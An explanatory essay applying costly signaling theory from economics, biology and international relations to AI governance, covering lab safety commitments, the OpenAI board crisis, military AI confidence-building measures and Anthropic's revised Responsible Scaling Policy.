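# Costly signaling theory applied to AI governance commitments and AI-risk concern

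## What makes a signal believable

Costly signaling theory is about when a statement or action reveals what its sender really intends. It applies when a sender knows something about itself that a receiver wants to know, and some senders would gain by giving a false impression. Economists used it to explain hiring, biologists to explain the peacock's tail, and political scientists to explain threats and promises between states. The same problem arises in AI governance whenever a company or government promises restraint, or when someone warns about the dangers of AI and listeners wonder about the motive.

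Suppose two companies build advanced AI systems, but only one would delay a product if its tests revealed a danger. Both can publish "we put safety first", and both have reason to, since customers, recruits and regulators like to hear it. Economists call the hidden characteristic, here whether a company is careful or careless, the sender's *type*. When all types send the same signal, the outcome is *pooling*, and the receiver learns nothing about the sender's type from the signal. In a *separating equilibrium*, different types send different signals and no type would do better by switching, so the receiver can tell them apart.

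### Cheap talk

"We put safety first" is *cheap talk*, a message that costs nothing to send or break. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such talk can be credible, contrary to a common view among economists, but does not generally lead to efficient outcomes. Its credibility depends largely on how far the two parties want the same thing. If a driver tells an oncoming driver which side of the road she will take, the other has good reason to believe her, because both want to avoid a crash.

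A sender whose interests only partly overlap with the receiver's can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. A lab that wanted its regulator to react slightly less strongly than the facts warranted might credibly report "low risk" or "high risk", but not a risk of 37 on a scale of 100, because the regulator would expect the lab to shade any exact figure downward. According to the entry *Cheap Talk* in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, more biased experts convey noisier information, and longer exchanges, additional experts and contracts can improve communication.

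In the MIT lecture *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) names two kinds of game in which talk conveys no information in any equilibrium: those in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and those in which the sender wants the same response from the receiver whatever the truth is. The two AI companies are close to the second case. Each wants the public's trust whether it is careful or careless, so the public learns very little from the sentence.

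### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how a cost can make a signal believable when words alone would not. In his central example, an employer cannot observe applicants' productivity before hiring them. Low-productivity workers are worth 1 to the employer and high-productivity workers are worth 2. Anyone can acquire an amount of education y, which in this model adds nothing to productivity. It costs a low-productivity worker y, in money and effort, and a high-productivity worker y/2.

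Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education is worth 2 and anyone with less is worth 1, and pays accordingly. No one then has a reason to choose any level except zero or exactly y*. A low-productivity worker stays at zero if a wage of 1 beats a wage of 2 minus the cost of the education:

1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.

A high-productivity worker buys the education if

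2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

So for any requirement between 1 and 2, the two groups choose different levels of education, and the results of hiring confirm the employer's original belief. For example, at y* = 1.5, a low-productivity worker who got the education would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, while a high-productivity worker ends up with 1.25.

This result depends on what Spence called a critical assumption, that signaling costs less for more productive workers. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the wage offer in the same way and the employer would learn nothing. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If education came only in amounts of one unit or three, three units would cost high-productivity workers more than they gained, and one unit would not deter less productive workers.

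The sorting can also be wasteful. With equal numbers in the two groups and no signaling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. In the separating equilibrium, low-productivity workers get 1, and high-productivity workers net less than 1.5 because y* is above 1. Everyone is worse off, though no one is acting irrationally. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 wastes more resources without improving the sorting. Signaling can benefit high-productivity workers when they are a minority. If they are a quarter of the population, the average wage without signaling is 1.25, and a y* of 1.2 leaves them with 1.4.

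The same market also has pooling equilibria. If the employer assumes that anyone without the credential is worth only 1 and treats those who have it as average, everyone may buy the credential as long as it costs less than the wages they would lose without it. The credential then gives the employer no information about who is more productive. A safety document that every AI company publishes because its absence would look bad would work the same way.

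The model fits AI less well in one respect. Spence had in mind people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of the signal takes the place of that reputation. Leading AI companies and governments are few and face the same audiences for years, so their words may be more believable than a one-time job applicant's.

### Handicaps and trade-offs

Biologists encountered a similar problem in explaining the peacock's train, which attracts mates but seems to make survival harder. Charles Darwin thought the reproductive gain outweighed the harm. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that the train attracts mates because surviving with such a handicap proves a male's quality. He later generalized this into the handicap principle, which holds that signals must be costly, and even wasteful, to be reliable.

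Many biologists were skeptical of the idea until Grafen (1990) modeled it mathematically in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. In the model, females cannot see a male's quality, so they infer it from how much he chooses to advertise. Advertising lowers his fitness, and a better assessment raises it. Grafen also assumed that the marginal cost of advertising, relative to the marginal gain from a better assessment, is smaller for better males. Under these conditions, there is a stable outcome in which better males advertise more and females infer each male's quality correctly. Grafen also proved the converse, that in any stable outcome of this kind, signals are honest, costly, and costlier for worse males.

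Grafen's worked example shows why the signal is honest. A male's chance of survival is q raised to the power a. Doubling a from 1 to 2 lowers that chance from 0.8 to 0.64 for a male with q = 0.8, a loss of a fifth, and from 0.3 to 0.09 for a male with q = 0.3, a loss of seven tenths. Grafen nevertheless drew a conclusion much closer to Zahavi's: "The signal is selected because it reduces the fitness of its bearer."

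Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. On their reading, each male in the model invests the amount that maximizes his fitness, so he wastes nothing. A low-quality male doesn't exaggerate because he would lose more in survival than he gained in matings. Penn and Számadó add that later theoretical work found that the costs honest signalers bear in equilibrium are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Differences in the benefits signalers receive can also sustain honesty, even when their costs are the same.

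Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, build on this criticism to propose a replacement for the handicap principle, called signaling trade-off theory. A trade-off exists when one quantity, such as survival, cannot rise unless another, such as reproduction, falls. Signals are honest when strong and weak individuals face different trade-offs, so that the best choice for a strong individual is a bad choice for a weak one. If a signal does no harm to a strong animal but ruins a weak one, trade-off theory predicts honesty and the handicap principle does not. The theories also differ on a signal that seriously harms strong and weak animals equally, which trade-off theory predicts bluffers will use. Trade-off theory also covers deception. For example, animals near death sometimes exaggerate their displays because they have little future left to protect.

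Számadó and his coauthors hold that the evidence refutes the handicap principle, citing studies of peacocks' trains, deer antlers and chicks' begging calls that failed to find the predicted costs. They are the principle's most determined opponents, and many textbooks still teach it. But there is little left to dispute on the point that matters for AI, because Grafen's model already required the signal to cost lower-quality males more, as Spence's required it to cost less productive workers more. Spence's algebra also allows an honest signal that is nearly free. If y years of education cost less productive workers a₁y and more productive workers a₂y, the level that separates them, y*, must lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. As a₂ approaches zero with y* fixed, the signal costs the more productive workers almost nothing, while imitating them would still cost the others more than they would gain.

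The cost of a signal is a poor guide to its sincerity. István Zachar argues in *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research) that we should ask what faking a signal would cost the sender, taking into account what else the sender could have done, rather than how costly the signal is. A large donation to safety research reveals little if a careless company would gladly make it for the publicity. A careful company might lose almost nothing by opening its test records to inspectors, while a careless one might lose a great deal.

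### Threats between states

In international relations, a government often has to convince others today of what it will do next month. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to do this. A leader can *sink costs*, for example by mobilizing troops, which uses money the state will not get back whatever happens next. Or a leader can *tie hands* by making a commitment that harms the leader only if he or she breaks it. The usual example is a public threat that exposes the leader to *audience costs*, the penalty that voters impose for backing down. For an AI company, the audience might be its customers or staff.

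A sunk cost is informative because a state with little at stake would not have spent the money, but it does not change the later choice between fighting and conceding. Tying hands changes that choice by making it worse to back down. Few signals do only one of these. Mobilizing an army, for example, uses up money, but it also affects the later choice because it improves the odds of winning and usually happens in public.

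In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff in equilibrium: they do not sink costs or tie their hands and then fail to respond when challenged. This is because a resolute state would send a strong signal, so an opponent would read a half-hearted one as weakness. Leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who makes a public threat loses nothing if the opponent gives way, but may otherwise have to fight where a quiet retreat was once possible.

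Real leaders do bluff, and Fearon named this as a puzzle his results left open. Historical case studies also raised doubts about whether audience costs matter much. Quek (2020) notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found hardly any evidence that audience costs were decisive in even one. Trachtenberg argued that democratic leaders prefer vague threats that leave them room to retreat, and that opponents pay little attention when leaders do commit themselves. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, also found little sign of the mechanism in their case studies.

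Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that these two claims are hard to reconcile. If leaders avoid clear threats because such threats would bind them, opponents have good reason to notice when a leader makes one. Leaders would have no need to avoid public threats if opponents were right to ignore them. Slantchev also took a counterexample from Trachtenberg's own cases. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign minister stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered heavy political damage at home when it settled for what the public saw as a humiliation. But Slantchev conceded a serious gap in Fearon's original model, which assumed that audiences punish a retreat and did not explain why they would.

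Archives may be unable to show whether leaders use audience costs to make their threats believable. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, point out that a leader who planned to use public anger as a commitment device would be unlikely to write the plan down, since the public would be less likely to play its part if it found out. They think the theory's weakest point is its assumption that the public knows enough about a crisis to punish anyone. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimated the size of audience costs statistically for each country and found that a free press and rules for removing leaders are important determinants. They also found that higher audience costs embolden a country to start disputes but deter others from starting them, with more peace overall. Their model assumes that audience costs exist, so the estimates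 are better evidence of when those costs are large than of whether leaders use them. If audience costs are to make an AI company's promise believable, someone has to be able to see a breach and care about it.

### Four kinds of cost

Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the signaler bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on the signaler's later conduct. A sunk cost is incurred at the time of signaling, regardless of later conduct, while tying hands creates a later cost that depends on it. Treating timing and dependence on conduct as separate properties gives four mechanisms, which a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, later applied to AI.

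| | Cost is the same whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays at the time of signaling** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Sender pays later** | Installment cost | Tying hands |

An *installment cost* is one the sender will have to pay in the future whatever it does. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. According to Quek, the specialized infrastructure for storing the weapons at existing bases costs $384 million in total, and running a single base costs roughly $260 million a year. If the sender can stop paying, the signal needs a further commitment to back it up.

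A *reducible cost* is one the sender incurs when signaling and can recover by keeping its word. A state that builds bomb shelters before a war has already borne part of the cost of fighting, so its threat to fight becomes less costly to carry out. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy announced the evacuation of military families from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation added little to American firepower, but it reduced the cost of a war if one came. Quek's everyday example is someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed.

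In December 2017 he tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Everyone read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly", and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

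| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made threats clearly more credible than costless ones under three of the mechanisms. With installment costs, that difference could be due to chance, although high-cost threats were more credible than low-cost ones. Small costs helped only when X could recover them. Under the other mechanisms, threats were rated slightly less credible at a cost of 2 than at 0, but these differences could be due to chance. Quek suggests that people find it natural for a sender to want its money back, and that under the other mechanisms a small payment may look half-hearted, as Fearon had supposed.

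The finding about small costs is weaker than it looks. Under the reducible-cost wording, X has paid 10 and gets 10 back if it fulfills the threat. Under the tied-hands wording, X pays 10 only if it does not fulfill the threat. Once Z has refused to withdraw, X's final balance is the same under both wordings, and the ratings are nearly the same too, at 4.04 and 4.18 for the low cost and 4.95 and 4.91 for the high one. The large gap is at a cost of zero, where the four groups' average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Since the threat cost nothing in all four groups, the wording alone seems to have moved ratings by more than a point. The advantage of small recoverable costs may therefore be due in large part to an unusually low rating at zero cost.

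The experiments also measured only what people believe about a signal, which can differ from what the signal reveals. In earlier games that Quek ran for real money, senders he had assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid.

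## The case for costly signals between AI companies and between states

Governments and companies that develop AI can easily misread each other. The same model can help with hospital paperwork and with military planning, so training one reveals little about a state's intentions. Misjudged intentions can escalate a crisis that neither side wanted, and statements alone are not very convincing when trust is low. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of the Georgetown think tank CSET argued that costly signals could make such misreadings less likely. A government or company that would lose money, reputation or political support by going back on its word gives others more reason to believe it.

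CSET matched AI measures to each of Quek's four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | AI measures |
|---|---|
| Tying hands | Public AI policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers |
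| Reducible costs | Investment in more interpretable models, work on AI investment standards, alternative design principles |

The report's general definition of costly signals is narrower than this list. It covers statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down, but a sender bears sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its word. Some of the measures may also be weak signals. A careless company might pay for testing facilities or interpretable models because they help it fix its products. The spending is informative only if it exceeds what a careless company would spend anyway.

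CSET applied the framework to three cases: military AI, "democratic AI" and large language models. Democratic AI means AI that governments and developers design and use with commitments to human rights, civil liberties and privacy. When the United States promotes it, it sends a strong message about American values, but it may alienate partners who do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. The United States may lose partners even if it lives up to its principles, but charges of hypocrisy hurt most if it doesn't, so the risk of facing them gives others some reason to believe the commitment.

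CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that signaling has limits. Some signals are unintentional, companies may count costs differently from governments, and several signals sent at once can contradict each other. Openness can also conflict with privacy and security. The summary therefore recommends that policymakers practice using costly signals in tabletop exercises, including with rival states, before a crisis.

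### The GPT-4 system card and the delay of Claude

The language-model case compares two companies. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, which describes a model's risks and the developer's tests and safeguards. Researchers interested in those risks received it well, but CSET judged it less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier as a low-key "research preview", using a less advanced model that its customers already had. The launch set off a rush among competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through internal review.

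Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET saw the delay as evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue to avoid a careless race, and called the lost revenue an installment cost.

Only part of the cost of delaying Claude was an installment cost, which a sender has to pay in the future whatever it does. Anthropic could have stopped losing revenue at any time by releasing Claude, and the revenue it had already lost by the time outsiders could assess the delay was a sunk cost. The installment cost was the lasting damage, such as customers who had settled on ChatGPT and would not switch. Part of the cost was also reducible if a reputation for caution later won Anthropic customers whom it would lose by becoming careless.

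The delay also probably wouldn't have cost a careless lab more, since a month without sales costs the same whatever a company's motives. Waiting does give a careful lab a slower race, which a careless lab may not value, and that difference in benefits can keep a signal honest. But a careless lab might also wait because its product was unfinished or it had too few chips to serve customers.

Anthropic may not have expected to lose much, either. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so a lab that held back a chatbot before November 2022 had little reason to think it was giving up a lot of money. We can infer a sender's priorities from a sacrifice only to the extent that the sender expected to make it.

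The comparison is also uneven because OpenAI held its model back too. OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022 and that it had been testing and improving the model since, a delay of about seven months. The card may also have been a better signal than its modest cost suggests, since alarming test results would have cost more to publish, although each company chooses which results to publish.

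In April 2026 Anthropic used both kinds of signal at once. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected technology partners because it considered the model's hacking abilities too advanced for broad release. This time outsiders could see the restraint while Anthropic was still forgoing sales. But the announcement also advertised the model's power, a benefit that a careless lab would also have wanted.

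### The OpenAI board crisis

Toner was a member of OpenAI's board when *Decoding Intentions* came out in October 2023. On November 17 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The evidence does not support treating the paper as a main cause of the firing, as some early news coverage did.

There is good evidence of a dispute over the paper. The New York Times saw an email in which Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner. According to Futurism, he wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner defended the paper as academic work on how hard it is for the public to understand AI developers' intentions.

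The Times also reported, citing an unnamed person involved in the conversations, that senior OpenAI leaders had discussed removing Toner from the board. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, confirmed much of this in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He testified that he had discussed the idea with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point." He remembered the article as praising Anthropic and thought that publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member. Toner has also accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her out. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment on her remarks.

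The board said it fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Before the firing, Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that he had wanted Altman fired, but acknowledged relying on secondhand information for parts of the memo. Toner has said that the press overplayed the paper and that directors were already seriously discussing Altman's removal when the dispute arose. In testimony that a jury heard in May 2026, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The Daily Journal reported this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy she described. On this evidence, the dispute over the paper further damaged trust that was already failing.

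The episode is also an example of costly signaling. A director of OpenAI who praises a rival takes a risk that an outside analyst does not, so her praise should be more informative. Praise is less informative if the speaker was already inclined to give it, and OpenAI's lawyer tried to weaken the inference this way at Sutskever's deposition. He asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's cofounder Daniela Amodei. If directors can lose their seats for criticizing a company in public, their silence is weak evidence that all is well.

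### Confidence-building measures for military AI

States have long used confidence-building measures to avoid wars that start by accident or misunderstanding. CSET gives the example of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline works because both sides want to avoid an accidental war, not because of its sunk and installment costs, which are small.

American and Chinese experts who met through the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University decided to write parallel glossaries of AI terms, so that each side would know what the other meant when discussing national security. The project required only the experts' time. A government planning to misuse military AI could support it as readily as any other, so the glossaries are no evidence of either side's intentions, but they make an honest message harder to misunderstand.

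In 2023 the US State Department issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. This is an attempt to tie hands, since a government that publicly endorses principles should face consequences for ignoring them. The declaration began as a unilateral statement, and *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (CNAS, 2023) urged the United States to bring in its closest allies. More signatories would mean more governments with standing to complain about a breach. But armed forces keep much of their AI work secret, so a breach might go unnoticed.

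AI may also make signals harder to read. A commentary in Just Security warns that states may become less able to send and recognize signals as machines take over more of warfighting and intelligence. A company's product launch can also affect what a foreign government believes about the US government, even if the US government had no part in it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

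### Threats and reassurances

Fearon modeled threats, but most AI commitments are reassurances. A threat is a promise to fight if pushed, while a reassurance is a promise not to hurt others if they let the sender grow stronger. A resolute state can often make a threat while losing little, but even an honest sender usually has to give something up to reassure others, as when a state gives up a weapon to prove it will not attack.

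Patell and Guest show that this difference can make some costly signals fail entirely. They imagine that the United States seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning the power to get its way against any rival indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might attack first anyway. So they ask how the United States could show that it would not use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

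In their model, the US government is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival cannot tell which. The government sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose that war would cost the United States 10, and that exploiting the advantage would be worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If a sunk cost would persuade the rival not to attack, a restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 60, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 50. In general, with a war cost of *c* and a gain from exploitation of *V*, the signal *m* would have to satisfy both

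*m* ≤ *c*, or the restrained government would not send it, and

*m* ≥ *V* + *c*, or the aggressive government would copy it.

No signal can do both if *V* is above zero. Installment costs fail for the same reason. In Fearon's model, the state that most wants the prize is the one whose threat to fight is honest, so it can outspend a bluffer, whereas here the bluffer can outspend the honest state. AI companies may face the same problem, since a company that plans to cut corners may gain more from lighter regulation than one that would be careful anyway.

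Unlike Spence's model, this result assumes that the signal costs both types the same. Suppose instead that admitting inspectors cost a restrained government 5 in lost secrets but cost an aggressive one more than 60, because they would expose its plans. Only the restrained government would then admit them. Such inspections are difficult to design. Patell and Guest note that a rival would need to check the AI systems it knew about and rule out secret ones, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

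Tying hands can work even if reassurance costs both types the same. If exploiting the advantage would bring a penalty of at least 50, an aggressive government does no better by exploiting it than by holding back. Both types then make the commitment (a pooling outcome), so the rival can't tell them apart, but it no longer needs to because neither will exploit the advantage. Patell and Guest find that tied hands can also separate the types, but only if an aggressive government would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

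A penalty that large is hard to find. Penalties that seem heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*. Ordinary audience costs are especially doubtful. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit, and other governments might have little power left to retaliate.

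They also describe a *type-shift problem*. Signaling models usually assume that a sender's type is fixed, but governments change, and leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage. If the rival would lose *V*ᵦ when the United States exploited its advantage, waiting costs the rival *pV*ᵦ on average, while attacking costs *c*. It therefore waits only if

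*p* ≤ *c*/*V*ᵦ.

If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as war, any probability of domination above 10% is enough to make it attack. Patell and Guest present this as a threat to the tied-hands solution too, but that doesn't follow from their model. In that solution the penalty is large enough to restrain an aggressive government, so a government that turned aggressive would still hold back. Such a change is dangerous when the rival is relying on the government's good intentions, or when later leaders want dominance so much that the penalty no longer deters them.

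### Escrow, guarantees and doubt

Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals. The United States could place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. The deposit has to be as large as the penalty in the tied-hands case, but it does not depend on angry voters or on foreign governments that still have leverage. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, however, an aggressive government could wait until then. Keeping American AI chips indefinitely in a country outside US control could avoid this problem. American users could run the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The penalty would still have to be high enough to deter aggression but low enough for Washington to accept, and a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back by force.

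A more drastic option, called a *foreclosure guarantee*, would make it impossible or nearly impossible to exploit the advantage. For example, the United States might build AI systems that lack dangerous military capabilities or refuse to use them. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a system that designs no weapons may still make scientific discoveries that others turn into weapons. The guarantee would also have to cover every later system the first one helped build. Locking in an AI system's behavior this firmly could make mistakes harder to correct, and someone could use the same mechanism to lock in bad principles.

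Reassuring a rival is easier if the rival is uncertain, which Patell and Guest consider more realistic. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would abuse one. If the rival gives each possibility a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the overall risk of domination is 12.5%. That is just enough to justify an attack if domination would be ten times as bad as war. Lowering only the estimated chance of abuse to 30% reduces the overall risk to 7.5%, and the rival is then better off waiting. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

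Modest measures might be enough in that case, especially if combined. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Regular diplomacy could help with the type-shift problem by giving rivals new evidence about American aims. Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon barred the most secretive form of congressional reporting for weapons derived from AI, rivals might welcome the oversight, or they might conclude that such weapons were coming.

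## Whether AI companies' safety promises cost anything to break

A company that promises to hold back a dangerous AI model usually writes the promise itself, decides what it means, and can revise it. Skeptics conclude that such promises are cheap talk. A careless lab can publish the same policy as a careful one, receive the same praise, and change the wording once the policy gets in the way of a product.

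Defenders reply that companies face audience costs too. Staff may quit, customers may leave and regulators may tighten the rules if a company breaks its word. Defenders also point out that many of these promises are conditional. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy requiring certain safeguards, or a pause, if its models become able to do some dangerous thing. A company can easily keep such a promise until the danger appears, so it has little reason not to make it early. But that also weakens the promise as a signal, because a careless lab can keep it just as easily until then. Its good behavior is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when the condition is met.

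### The compliance record

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, securing them against theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the full team settled the rest.

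The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest (13%). Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Forum members may be more careful, or they may have more staff to write documents.

These scores measure disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. It does not prove a breach, because only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Some may have withheld details for security reasons, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three security measures.

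Scoring a point does not prove that a company is sincere either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with the nonprofit Thorn, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, so that outsiders can tell whether the commitment changed their behavior.

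A promise with a deadline is easier to check. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Elon Musk's xAI promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft ready by then. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, but it missed that deadline too and published the revision in August. The delay was easy to see, but the Seoul commitments set no penalty for it.

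### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models, and Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The company dropped that pledge on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters took effect in May 2025, at a cost the company considered reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

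Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it also lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. The US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The next safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible." Semafor quoted an executive who had told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

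Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it as a fix for a badly designed policy. He argued that rigid promises about a fast-moving technology can commit a company to measures that do little for safety. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Tying hands has this problem whenever the party that would bear the penalty also does the measuring.

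Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It calls the goals nonbinding but will grade itself on them. It kept its existing safeguards and committed to maintaining them whatever its competitors do.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund say they first reacted badly to the change and then warmed to it. They argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have moved governments to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the release would not have the same effect. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep.

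Williams and Freund also point out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge was therefore always conditional on paper, but they accept that Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and failed to correct that impression. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI labs as worthless.

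The change is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than either side tends to assume. A careful lab might drop the pledge because it believes that pausing alone would hand the lead to reckless rivals, while a careless lab would drop it to keep selling. The change is much better evidence of how binding the pledge was. In Fearon's model, leaders who tie their hands cannot untie them when a challenge comes. Anthropic was able to revise its pledge, and did so before its models reached the levels that required the most demanding safeguards. As a result, nobody saw it release a model in open defiance of the old policy, which would probably have caused more outrage than a revision.

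Anthropic put three more versions into effect by May 26, making four in about three months. It published a marked-up comparison with each of these three, so outsiders could at least see what had changed.

### The November statement and the share sale

On November 18, 2026, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology figures published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists signers including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. It names the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, as the organizer, but the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says it "joined" the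 coalition. The center's own charges include that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, put the sale at about $81 billion and reported that the stock closed its first day up 17%.

This sequence does not show whether breaking the pledge had an audience cost for Anthropic, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if the company had kept it. Investors had also known about the change for nine months, so they learned little from the statement.

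Shareholders' reactions are also a poor measure of how much the change hurt Anthropic. A pause would have cost them revenue, so they may have welcomed the change even if it did the company serious harm elsewhere. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it. If some of them would otherwise have worked there or defended it in public, losing them hurts the company, but the harm may take years to affect profits. The signatures are also hard to interpret. Someone who wants AI built as fast as possible is unlikely to have signed out of disappointment that Anthropic might no longer pause.

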